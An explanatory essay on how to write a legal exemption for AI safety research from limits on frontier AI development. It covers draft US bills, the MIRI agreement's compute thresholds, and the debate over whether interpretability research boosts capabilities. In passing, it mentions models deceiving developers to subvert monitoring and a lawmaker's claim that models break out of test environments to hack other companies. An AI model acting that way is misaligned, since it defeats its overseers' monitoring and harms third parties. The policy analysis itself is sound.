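# Exempting AI safety research from limits on AI development: how to draw the legal line

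## What a safety research exemption is and why the line is hard to draw

A safety research exemption is a provision that frees research on making artificial intelligence safer from legal limits on AI development. A government needs one when it decides to slow, license or forbid work on more capable AI systems. People who study how those systems might do harm use much the same computers and techniques as people who make them more powerful, and quite often they are the same people. A law that restricts work on more powerful systems will therefore usually restrict safety research too, unless it addresses that research separately.

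AI models are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a model, developers run it on huge amounts of data while an automatic procedure adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and only a few companies can afford to train them.

### Safety research and capabilities research

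Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, or to find out how likely they are to cause it. Capabilities research is work that enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. The three branches of safety research that matter most for an exemption are interpretability, evaluation and alignment training.

Interpretability is the study of how a trained model computes its outputs from its internal activity. Because an automatic procedure sets the model's parameters, even the developer does not know what most of them do. A researcher might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a model writes code with a security hole, then check whether suppressing the pattern makes the code safer.

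An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A team might connect a model to a sealed-off computer network, plant twenty known security flaws there and count how many the model exploits. A low count means little if the team didn't try hard to get the model to succeed, so evaluators also use prompting, tools or extra training to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation.

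Alignment training changes a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. For example, a developer could ask a model thousands of questions, including many it cannot answer, and reward it for responding "I don't know" to those instead of making something up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that safety research matters because whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong. Dario Amodei has a stake in the question, since he runs Anthropic, which builds frontier models and would gain from a generous exemption. Still, a regulator that wants to know whether a model is dangerous can examine little besides the model's internals, its training and its test results.

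The line is hard to draw because safety research is defined by what the researcher intends and capabilities research by what the work brings about, so one project can be both. The researcher who suppresses insecure code also makes a better programming assistant. A model that admits what it doesn't know is more useful to a paying customer. Any developer who wants a better hacking model can use the planted security flaws to score it during training. These gains are capability side effects (the literature often calls them "capabilities externalities"), and their size is a question of fact that no definition can settle.

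Work that makes a model more capable may also make it safer. A more capable model may follow instructions more reliably or make fewer careless mistakes, so a developer can plausibly describe much of its ordinary product work as safety work.

### Two ways to get an exemption wrong

An exemption that is too wide lets capabilities work pass as safety work. A company that wants to train a bigger model could falsely describe the project as alignment research in its application. A wide exemption also lets through sincere safety projects whose results happen to make models much more capable. These are harder for an enforcer to deal with because nobody has lied, so penalties for false statements don't apply.

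An exemption can also be too narrow, so that the law stops work that would make AI safer. Slow approval can stop research as well as refusal can. If permission takes six months, the model a team wanted to study may be out of use by the time the answer arrives. The paperwork is also harder for some researchers than for others. A large company has lawyers to file the forms, while a doctoral student may pick another topic instead. More of the safety research would then probably end up inside the companies that the law exists to regulate.

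Loosening a given test for what counts as safety research means wrongly refusing fewer safety projects but wrongly exempting more of other kinds. Only a better test reduces both errors. How to weigh them depends on what the law is for. If a slowdown is meant to give safety research time to catch up, a narrow exemption holds back the research that was supposed to use that time, while a wide one lets AI development continue, so no time is gained. Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. A regulator can reconsider a refused project next year, though a year is long in this field, but nobody can recall a training method once it is public. That is a reason to be strict about research whose results would spread quickly and make a large difference, but a poor reason to be strict about other research.

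### The bills before Congress

Until recently this problem was somewhat academic, because American lawmakers had no serious proposal to limit how fast AI improves. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability.

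By December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI, none of which is yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ a lot in what they would restrict, and so in how much safety research they would cover.

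Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. As an example, the Center for American Progress cites GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to a preview for selected partners at the government's request until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. A rule about release leaves most laboratory work alone, because most research on a model doesn't require releasing it. It would still restrict research that depends on release, such as when a developer wants to publish a model's weights so that outsiders can study them.

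Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dates from July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July text has twenty-two definitions, and "safety research" is not among them. Several of the definitions nonetheless bear on safety research, and they mostly lump it together with everything else:

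- A model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The total includes later fine-tuning and other substantial modification, whatever the purpose, so the computation that a developer spends on making a model honest counts like any other.
- The heavier duties fall on developers above certain levels of revenue and "AI-related development expenditures", starting at $50 million and $1 billion over three years. Money spent on security and evaluation counts towards the second figure. Few companies would cross a billion-dollar line because of their testing budget, but the drafters plainly saw no need to separate the two kinds of spending.
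- To "deploy" a model does not include giving a third party access for the primary purpose of "developing or evaluating" it. An outside evaluator benefits from this, and so does a business partner who is helping to make the model more powerful.
- A model that deceives its developer in order to subvert monitoring can amount to a "critical safety incident", but not if the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

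Only the last of these applies specifically to safety work. It is sensible because, without it, a team testing for deception would create an incident each time it found some. But it covers only test results and does not permit anyone to train or study anything.

The LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists emergency orders among the July bill's stronger powers. The Secretary of Commerce could use them to suspend or restrict a developer's training as well as its deployment. An order to stop training would also stop alignment training unless the order exempted it. The regulator could not easily have added a general exemption later. The official summary, Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". It covers safety frameworks, the licensing of independent verifiers, the criteria for major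 modifications, and increases in the thresholds.

The problem becomes acute with the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released as an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, as a discussion draft on 2 December. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

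Each of these limits would affect safety research differently. A limit on inputs would presumably cover computing power, which alignment teams need as much as anyone. A company with a fixed allowance would then have to choose between its safety experiments and its next product, and would probably often choose the product. A limit on the growth of capabilities would leave most safety work alone but would restrict any project that greatly increased capabilities as a side effect. A limit on automating AI research would apply to a company that has AI agents run its alignment experiments, because those experiments are AI research too.

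Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for safety research in any of the three bills. Neither does the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Summaries leave things out, so this is weak evidence about the drafts. In the same announcement, Beyer invited further comment on the text, so there is still time to propose an exemption. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a project exempt from the federal limits could still fall under a stricter limit in its own state.

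### Exclusion, licence exception and safe harbour

"Exemption" covers at least three legal devices, and they do quite different things for a researcher.

With an exclusion, the rule does not apply to the work. In the July FRONTIER text, for example, sharing a model to give evaluators access falls outside the meaning of "deploy". The EU AI Act also excludes some research. The researcher does not have to file anything or wait for approval. However, the regulator may never learn that the project exists, and researchers must judge for themselves whether they qualify and bear the consequences if they are wrong.

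Under a licence exception, a term from export law, the rule still applies, but the government gives advance permission to everyone who meets stated conditions. A law that required a licence for large training runs could allow alignment experiments without an individual application if the developer registered each one, stayed below a set amount of computation and kept records for inspectors. This requires more paperwork than an exclusion, but it lets the regulator check whether developers meet the conditions.

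A safe harbour protects people from liability if they have followed certain practices, but it does not by itself permit anything that the law forbids. It could matter a great deal to evaluators under the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Jacobs complained in November that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Developers may test less if they fear a lawsuit after every such accident, but they may not bother to seal the test environment properly if they are safe from lawsuits. The protection would therefore have to depend on precautions that someone can verify.

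The devices can also work together. A small academic project might need only an exclusion, while a company testing a dangerous model might need both permission to run the test and some protection if it goes wrong.

### Six projects

Problems with abstract definitions of safety research tend to show up only when someone applies them to actual projects. The six projects below are invented, but each resembles work a regulator could expect to see.

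1. A university group takes an open model with 8 billion parameters, one that anybody can download, and splits its internal activity into features that a person can read.
2. A company uses findings from interpretability to redesign its training so that its models learn faster.
3. An independent evaluator writes long software tasks, to measure how much work AI systems can do on their own, and publishes them.
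4. A company tunes a model to bring out its greatest hacking ability before release, in order to learn the worst that a criminal could do with it.
5. A company trains a model to be honest.
6. A company trains a new frontier-scale model "to study alignment".

Most people would probably exempt the university group but not the company that wants faster learning. But the company may be using the university's published findings, and it would be hard to distinguish the two projects with a rule based only on technique. The evaluator never trains a model, but any developer can use the published tasks as training material. The hacking project is clearly meant to improve safety, but it deliberately produces the most dangerous object on the list.

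Honesty training looks harmless, but it also improves a product that the company sells. The stated purpose of the new frontier-scale model may be sincere, since some problems may appear only in models of that size, but the company will still own the model after the study ends.

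## Deciding what the rule restricts, and exempting projects by size

Which of the six projects needs an exemption depends on what the law restricts. Drafters who begin by defining safety research can easily write an exemption for a project the law doesn't restrict and overlook another that it stops.

A cap on the computation used to train a model affects only people who train models. An independent evaluator who writes tasks and runs other people's models on them needs no exemption, but a company that wants to train a new frontier-scale model "to study alignment" would need one before it could start.

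A licence to develop covers nearly everything a developer does with a powerful model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals from 2023 onwards, recommends a treaty along these lines, under which development above a computation threshold would require "rigorous oversight", with audits of the models and of the developer's security and governance. A company with a licence could probably do its hacking-ability test and its honesty training under that licence, but an outside group that wanted to retrain the same model would need its own.

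Requiring approval before release, as in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, mainly affects projects that depend on a release, such as the university group's study of an open model. It could also delay the benefits of honesty training. If the law treats a retrained model as new, a company that has trained its model to lie less must wait for approval before customers get the more honest version.

A ban on research topics applies no matter how little computing power the work needs. It can cover the training redesign while the company is still testing ideas on small models, a stage the other restrictions mostly can't cover. It might also cover the university group's work if a regulator decided that readable features help people build better models.

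### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest draft so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It combines several of these restrictions in an agreement between states, with fifteen articles and a commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think that building it with anything like present methods could well lead to human extinction. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

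Article IV prohibits any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over the training code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. Below 10^22, developers may train models without telling anyone. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run at the upper limit at around a million dollars.

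Article VIII deals with research and applies whatever the size of the project. It names four kinds of "Restricted Research":

- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed to get there
- methods for training across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the thresholds
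- advances in making AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a fifth kind, research into forms of AI other than machine learning. The newer text covers such research in its opening paragraph instead. The change to the first kind matters more for safety researchers. The earlier wording restricted any change to frontier methods that would "improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". A new method of honesty training improves a model, so it could easily have been restricted. Under the newer wording it probably wouldn't be, because the improvement has to be significant and lead towards superintelligence.

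A Research Controls division, part of the coalition's technical body, would classify all Restricted Research as either Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled research and let the division review it. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish Banned research, and this prohibition would raise free-speech problems in the United States. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could propose changes to them. In urgent cases, the technical body's director-general could change a boundary immediately for thirty days, so a safety team might suddenly have to stop working on its topic.

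### What the draft provides for safety research

Neither Article VIII nor Article IX, which covers enforcement of the research rules, exempts safety research by name. Article VIII permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, but this is little help to most safety researchers, because they study general-purpose models.

The nearest thing to an exemption is a paragraph in Article IV that lets the technical body authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the director-general considers safe. A carve-out could allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a run in the monitored range. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, describes these as specialised runs, for example for "narrow safety or medical" purposes. This is a licence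 exception, but nobody has yet written its conditions, and either the United States or China could veto it. The paragraph mentions evaluations but not alignment training or interpretability. It lifts only the limits on training, so a topic that the division had banned would stay banned.

The list of approved techniques would also cause problems for alignment researchers. Any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on a whitelist that the technical body maintains, and a new alignment method would not be on it yet. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors treat novel methods in a monitored run as evidence that someone has done restricted research. A team that had invented a better way to train for honesty could test it freely on a small model, but testing it on a large one would look like a violation unless the technical body had already approved the method.

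The commentary on Article VIII makes it even less clear how far safety research would be restricted. The article covers only "significant" or "dramatic" gains. According to the commentary, however, a ban would need to cover all research that might increase capabilities or make training more efficient, including advances in post-training (the further training that developers give a model after its main training run). Alignment training is mostly post-training. The article's wording would leave most of it unrestricted, but the Research Controls division could restrict much of it by following the commentary. A drafter who borrows from this text should settle in the article how much alignment training is covered, rather than leave that to the division.

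Article IX would have each country set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in "areas adjacent to Restricted Research". Safety researchers would be among the first it contacted, since they often work in the same companies as capabilities researchers. The coalition could interview them, monitor whether they change jobs and place auditors inside projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted ones. The earlier version, *Article IX*, would also have monitored researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues argue this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the leading conferences draw about 70,000 people.

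Article IX of the draft would require each country to have a secure channel for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" that meet the definition of Restricted Research. This provision would be worth copying into a domestic law because it covers sincere safety projects that turn out to have large capability side effects. But the draft does not protect people who make reports from penalties, which gives researchers a reason to keep quiet.

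These gaps matter because ending the agreement depends on safety research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research has a years-long record of solving the problems it takes on. A halt that also slows alignment research would therefore have to last longer.

### Objections to the research ban

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They defend it because capabilities grow from both more computation and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. This is a good argument for restricting the training redesign, but it doesn't show that the restriction has to cover alignment work with small side effects. The narrower wording of the newer Article VIII suggests that the drafters saw this.

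Another objection is that a halt on more capable models would deprive alignment research of its best tools. Stronger models make better research assistants, and researchers may need them to study problems that smaller models don't have. Some AI companies hope to have AI do much of the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may not be able to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence, and that systems capable enough to solve them would be more dangerous to build. They also doubt that anyone could be confident such systems were trustworthy, or could get useful work out of untrustworthy ones.

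If they are right, project 6, the new frontier-scale model, should not get an exemption just because its purpose is sincere. But the reply covers only building stronger systems, so a drafter can agree with everything MIRI believes about superintelligence and still broadly allow alignment experiments on existing models.

### How large the six projects are

The simplest exemption would cover every project below a certain size. Researchers could tell before they start whether they qualify, and nobody would have to judge their motives.

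Two rules of thumb give the size of a project in FLOP:

training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

running ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. To process a token, a model does roughly two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the formulas count only those.

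The university group first runs its model, with 8 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens and records the internal activity. That takes 2 × (8 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) = 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP. It then trains a second network, with 1 billion parameters, to break the activity into readable features, which takes another 6 × 10^9 × (4 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^19. The total is about 9 × 10^19. With similar assumptions for the other projects, the sizes are:

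| Project | Parameters and tokens | FLOP | Under the MIRI draft, by size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature study | as above | about 9 × 10^19 | free |
| 2. Training redesign, each trial | 1 billion, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | free |
| 3. Published evaluation tasks | no training | none that counts | free |
| 4. Hacking-ability tuning | 200 billion active, 1 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^21 | free |
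| 5. Honesty training | 200 billion active, 10 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^22 | needs approval |
| 6. Frontier-scale study | 200 billion active, 20 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^25 | prohibited |

Exempting projects by size gives the right result for the feature study and an arguable one for the frontier-scale model, which is 24 times over the limit. It gives poor results for the projects in between. Honesty training needs approval from two governments, while the company that deliberately makes its model better at hacking needs no approval. The size rule also exempts the training redesign, the project most people would least want exempted.

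The redesign is also the project that raises capabilities most relative to the computation it uses. If it takes eighty trials, using about 10^22 FLOP in total, and cuts the computation for later training by a fifth, it saves 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP on a single run the size of project 6. That is about 500 times what the trials used, and the company saves again on every later run. A project's size indicates how powerful a model it could produce, but not whether its methods could make other models more powerful.

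The project might also go unnoticed, because the MIRI draft allows sets of up to 16 H100s (a common AI chip made by Nvidia) outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, which is enough for all eighty trials. Article VIII might still forbid the project, but a saving of a fifth is hardly "dramatic". Five successive savings of that size, however, would reduce the computation needed to about a third of the original amount.

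### How to count training on an existing model

Whether honesty training stays under the limit depends heavily on how the law counts computation. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law added later training to that total, even one hour of honesty training would exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

The MIRI draft avoids this by measuring the added training separately. Post-training has its own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, and any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues explain that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so governments can't stop people from using them but can try to stop large modifications. Honesty training therefore needs approval but stays well below the ceiling. The July text of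 the FRONTIER Act instead counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total. This is less harmful there, because crossing the line triggers duties rather than a prohibition, but it would be a bad method for a law with a hard cap.

Counting each training run separately makes the limit easier to evade. A company could split its honesty training into two runs of 5 billion tokens, each using 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and neither would need permission. It could split any other training the same way. The draft treats a "large-scale hyperparameter search", in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings, as one training run. That might cover the eighty redesign trials, if inspectors learned of them. The definitions include no other rule for adding runs together, and a domestic law would need one, such as a total for all training on the same model within a year.

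Even a single run's compute can be hard to count. In reinforcement learning, a common method of alignment training, the model writes answers and the developer rewards the good ones. Writing the answers takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, on top of the 6 for training. With 7 billion tokens, the honesty project uses 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP for training alone, or 1.1 × 10^22 with the writing included. Under the draft, the project needs approval only if the writing counts. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities of this kind.

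### Why a stand-in fails

Lawmakers often regulate something they can measure in place of the thing they care about. Just as they limit speed to reduce dangerous driving, they can limit computation to restrict AI capability. MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably measure what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late. Developers can estimate computation before training begins, and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips. These are strong reasons to accept an imperfect measure when the aim is to prohibit dangerous models.

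Those reasons are weaker when the same number also decides who gets an exemption. The drafter needs to know whether a project will reduce harm and how much it will advance capabilities as a side effect, and computation is a poor guide to both. Alignment training on a large model takes a lot of computation because the model is large, and researchers can't reduce the amount much without studying a less relevant model. The same 10 billion tokens of honesty training on the university group's model would use only 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP and need no approval. An exemption by size therefore pushes safety research towards small models, whether or not the results carry over to the models people use.

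People also adapt to a measure once it decides what they may do. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for numerical limits. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but for cruisers it capped only the size of each ship, at 10,000 tons. The naval powers responded by building a new generation of heavy cruisers at or close to that size. The treaty did restrain battleships, but competition moved to cruisers. A size exemption for AI research would similarly encourage companies to look for improvements that they can find with many small experiments.

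The law can still use size to spare small projects the paperwork, provided that another rule covers those meant to make training cheaper or models stronger. The feature study would then need no permission, and the redesign would not be exempt just because each trial is small.

### Why thresholds weaken over time

Computation also becomes a worse measure of capability each year, because better algorithms and data let developers get the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP will match what a run of C × g^t FLOP achieves today.

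Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that g is about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts it at about 6. At the slower rate, it would take just under three years before a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP could match today's frontier-scale study, which uses 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At the faster rate, it would take less than two. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. The agreement's restrictions on research should slow this progress, but a law that only set a threshold would not.

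The newest evidence comes from Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which reports that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which has an interest in how governments measure its models but also has training records that outsiders lack. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP, so it would have missed most of them. Public estimates of their training computation were typically too high, so a regulator who relied on those estimates would not have realised that the models fell below the threshold.

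The MIRI draft lets the technical body keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, but each reduction catches more safety research. If the body lowered the 10^22 line by a factor of three each year, the hacking-ability test would need approval after two years, although the test itself had not changed. If the threshold kept falling, the exemption would shrink until it covered almost no one. Scher and colleagues warn that continued progress in algorithms would eventually make even ordinary consumer computers dangerous.

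Some researchers would measure the model instead. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and a lower loss generally means a stronger model. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better pretraining algorithms also reduce the loss, so unlike a computation threshold, this limit would not weaken as algorithms improve.

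A limit on pretraining loss alone would also change who needs an exemption. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which developers use later in training to teach a model to be honest, but also to write code and solve science problems. Such a limit would therefore allow the honesty training without an exemption, but it would also allow the hacking-ability tuning and any commercial project that used reinforcement learning to make a model more capable.

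## Whether interpretability research makes models more capable

The university group's feature study uses little computation and produces no new language model, so it easily passes a size test. Whether it should pass depends on what other people can do with the results. If understanding a model is a good way to improve it, a law that exempts interpretability research leaves developers free to use the findings to train stronger models.

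### How understanding a model could improve it

Most of the dispute is about mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out the steps by which a model reaches its outputs. Its most obvious commercial use is finding faults. When a model is bad at arithmetic, developers mostly change the training data or settings, train again and check the score. They would need fewer attempts if they could see which step fails. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) predicts that fine-tuning would go much faster if developers could reliably detect whether a network has learned a concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, adds that tracing how particular training examples influence a model's predictions could help developers choose better data.

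Interpretability research can also give engineers ideas for new architectures. An architecture is the arrangement of a network's calculations, which the developer fixes before training. If researchers discover how a trained model does something useful, an engineer can look for an arrangement that does the same thing with less computation.

Interpretability research could also make models cheaper to run. Sharkey and colleagues describe work on identifying computation that a model could skip without changing its final output. Skipping a quarter of the layers would cut the cost of each answer by roughly a quarter. A limit on training computation would not affect these savings, which a developer could use to run more copies of the model. Interpretability might also improve distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, by revealing what the smaller model has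 failed to learn.

Finally, researchers can steer what a model learns. Once they have found the internal activity that goes with a concept or skill, they can strengthen or weaken that activity. Safety researchers want this ability more than any other on the list, because it might let them train a model to be honest instead of hoping it turns out that way. The same method can also make a model better at mathematics.

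Sharkey and colleagues present most of these as things interpretability could do. They report that developers in 2025 still generally trained, tested and debugged their systems with techniques that did not rely on understanding the internals.

### The Hungry Hungry Hippos case

The best-documented dispute is about an architecture called H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos". The name puns on a children's game and on HiPPO, an earlier mathematical method that H3 uses.

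In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token in the text and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. If a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" on its first page, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" after "Mrs" on the tenth. The researchers argued that much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is processing comes from these heads.

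Induction heads depend on attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A state space model avoids this by reading the text in order and carrying forward a running summary. With H3, a state space model, the computation for a text of n tokens grows only as n log n. If the text grows from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, attention needs 10,000 times as much computation and H3 about 170 times as much. However, earlier state space models were worse at language than transformers.

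To find out why, H3's designers gave small models artificial tasks. One was associative recall, in which the model sees a list such as "a 4, b 7, c 2", then "b", and must answer "7". The designers sketched how a two-layer attention model could solve this task and credited Anthropic's paper as the inspiration. They then built a layer that let a state space model recall and compare tokens in a similar way. The interpretability finding helped them understand what a replacement for attention had to do, but they worked out the replacement themselves. The paper on a follow-up architecture, Hyena, also credits research on "mechanistic understanding of Transformers".

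*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, presented H3 as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It estimated that the two architectures would probably not speed up AI much, but treated the case as evidence that better understanding leads to better models, which it considered a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. It also said that secrecy has very serious drawbacks, and left open whether publishing was worth the risk.

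Lawrence Chan replied in the comments that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. Designers of earlier architectures had also credited interpretability, but as far as Chan knew, none of their ideas had contributed to a leading model or kept its advantage as models grew. Chan attributed this to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computation tend to beat designs built on human insights. There are exceptions, such as attention. Chan also admitted that this record was weak evidence, because so few ideas of any kind last that each failure reveals little. A single idea that did last could also have a very large effect.

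The essay also offered the guess that architectures of this type were unlikely to become the state of the art, which looks less certain now. By 2025, Sharkey and colleagues were listing state space models among the competitive alternatives to the transformer. The best known, Mamba, uses a simplified version of H3's design. It is still unclear how much interpretability contributed, because researchers had used recall tasks to test neural networks for years before anyone described induction heads, and H3's designers might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's paper. The case shows that an interpretability finding contributed to a useful architecture, but not that the architecture would have come later without it.

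Another commenter thought interpretability research as a whole did more harm than good, because alignment is harder than improving capabilities and fewer people work on it, so any general discovery about models will mostly help people working on capabilities. This commenter wanted researchers to study only what bears directly on safety, such as a model's values. Someone replied that if there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to alignment could help a great deal. Narrow research may also miss problems that nobody has thought of yet. A drafter who wanted to exempt only "targeted" interpretability would have to take a side in this argument without the data to settle it, which nobody has.

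### The argument over publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their essay partly because they were concerned about H3. They concluded that there is no general answer to whether interpretability research should be published, because it depends on how much a project helps alignment compared with capabilities. They considered foundational insights the most risky, since these can lead to changes in architecture or training. They considered methods for detecting something inside a model less risky, and further examples of a known finding hardly risky at all. They would share the risky work with a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely.

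They also warned that a small number of findings will have most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about whether the sixth will be harmful. Suppose one interpretability project in 200 leads to a large gain in capabilities. The chance that fifty projects in a row lead to no such gain is 0.995^50, or about 78%. A regulator could therefore learn little about that risk from a record of fifty harmless projects.

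*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares 2023) argues that some of the research should eventually be kept private. Nate Soares, of MIRI, supports interpretability and thought in 2023 that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expects that if it ever succeeds well enough to make a difference to safety, it will produce serious capability improvements first, so researchers would need to start working in private before that happens. He suggested a network across organisations whose members would share their findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance frontier capabilities.

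Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, argued that interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it was still very bad at explaining models. Bushnaq thought proper alignment might require enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by hand. Anyone who understood models that well could probably also improve enormously on today's architectures, since people found those largely by guesswork and it would be surprising if they were close to the best possible. If Bushnaq is right, a drafter can't expect interpretability to become really useful for safety without also making models more capable.

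One argument for openness, made by a commenter on Soares's essay, is that much of interpretability's output is software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. Secrecy would badly hurt a field that advances by many small improvements, though it would do little harm if a single insight were going to solve the problem. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months ahead of where they would otherwise be in five years' time if everyone who trained a model could also look inside it.

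Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who also contributed to Hobbhahn and Chan's collection, wanted a large field with many academics in it, including some who are excited about capabilities, and accepted that this made "do no harm" an unrealistic standard. Nanda thought that research that would do harm if published is mostly not worth doing, so the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish. Stephen Casper, in the same collection, observed that many methods for making a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse. Casper also doubted that interpretability was the right category to worry about, since any basic research on machine learning carries the same risk. A law that restricted only interpretability would therefore miss a lot of other research that is at least as likely to improve models.

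Interpretability research may contribute more to capabilities as AI gets more expensive. Another commenter on Soares's essay had assumed that most progress came from tinkering with architectures and seeing what worked. But tinkering costs more as models grow, which might lead researchers to look for ideas in interpretability instead. A law that caps training computation would strengthen that incentive, since developers could no longer get stronger models simply by making them bigger.

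### A challenge from 2023

In May 2023 Soares posted *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, which asked people to stop advancing the frontier of AI capabilities for its own sake. It exempted alignment researchers who occasionally advance capabilities as a side effect they regret. A commenter objected that nobody can cleanly separate the two kinds of work, because a successful interpretability tool is a debugging tool, and engineers in other fields progress much faster once they have good debugging tools.

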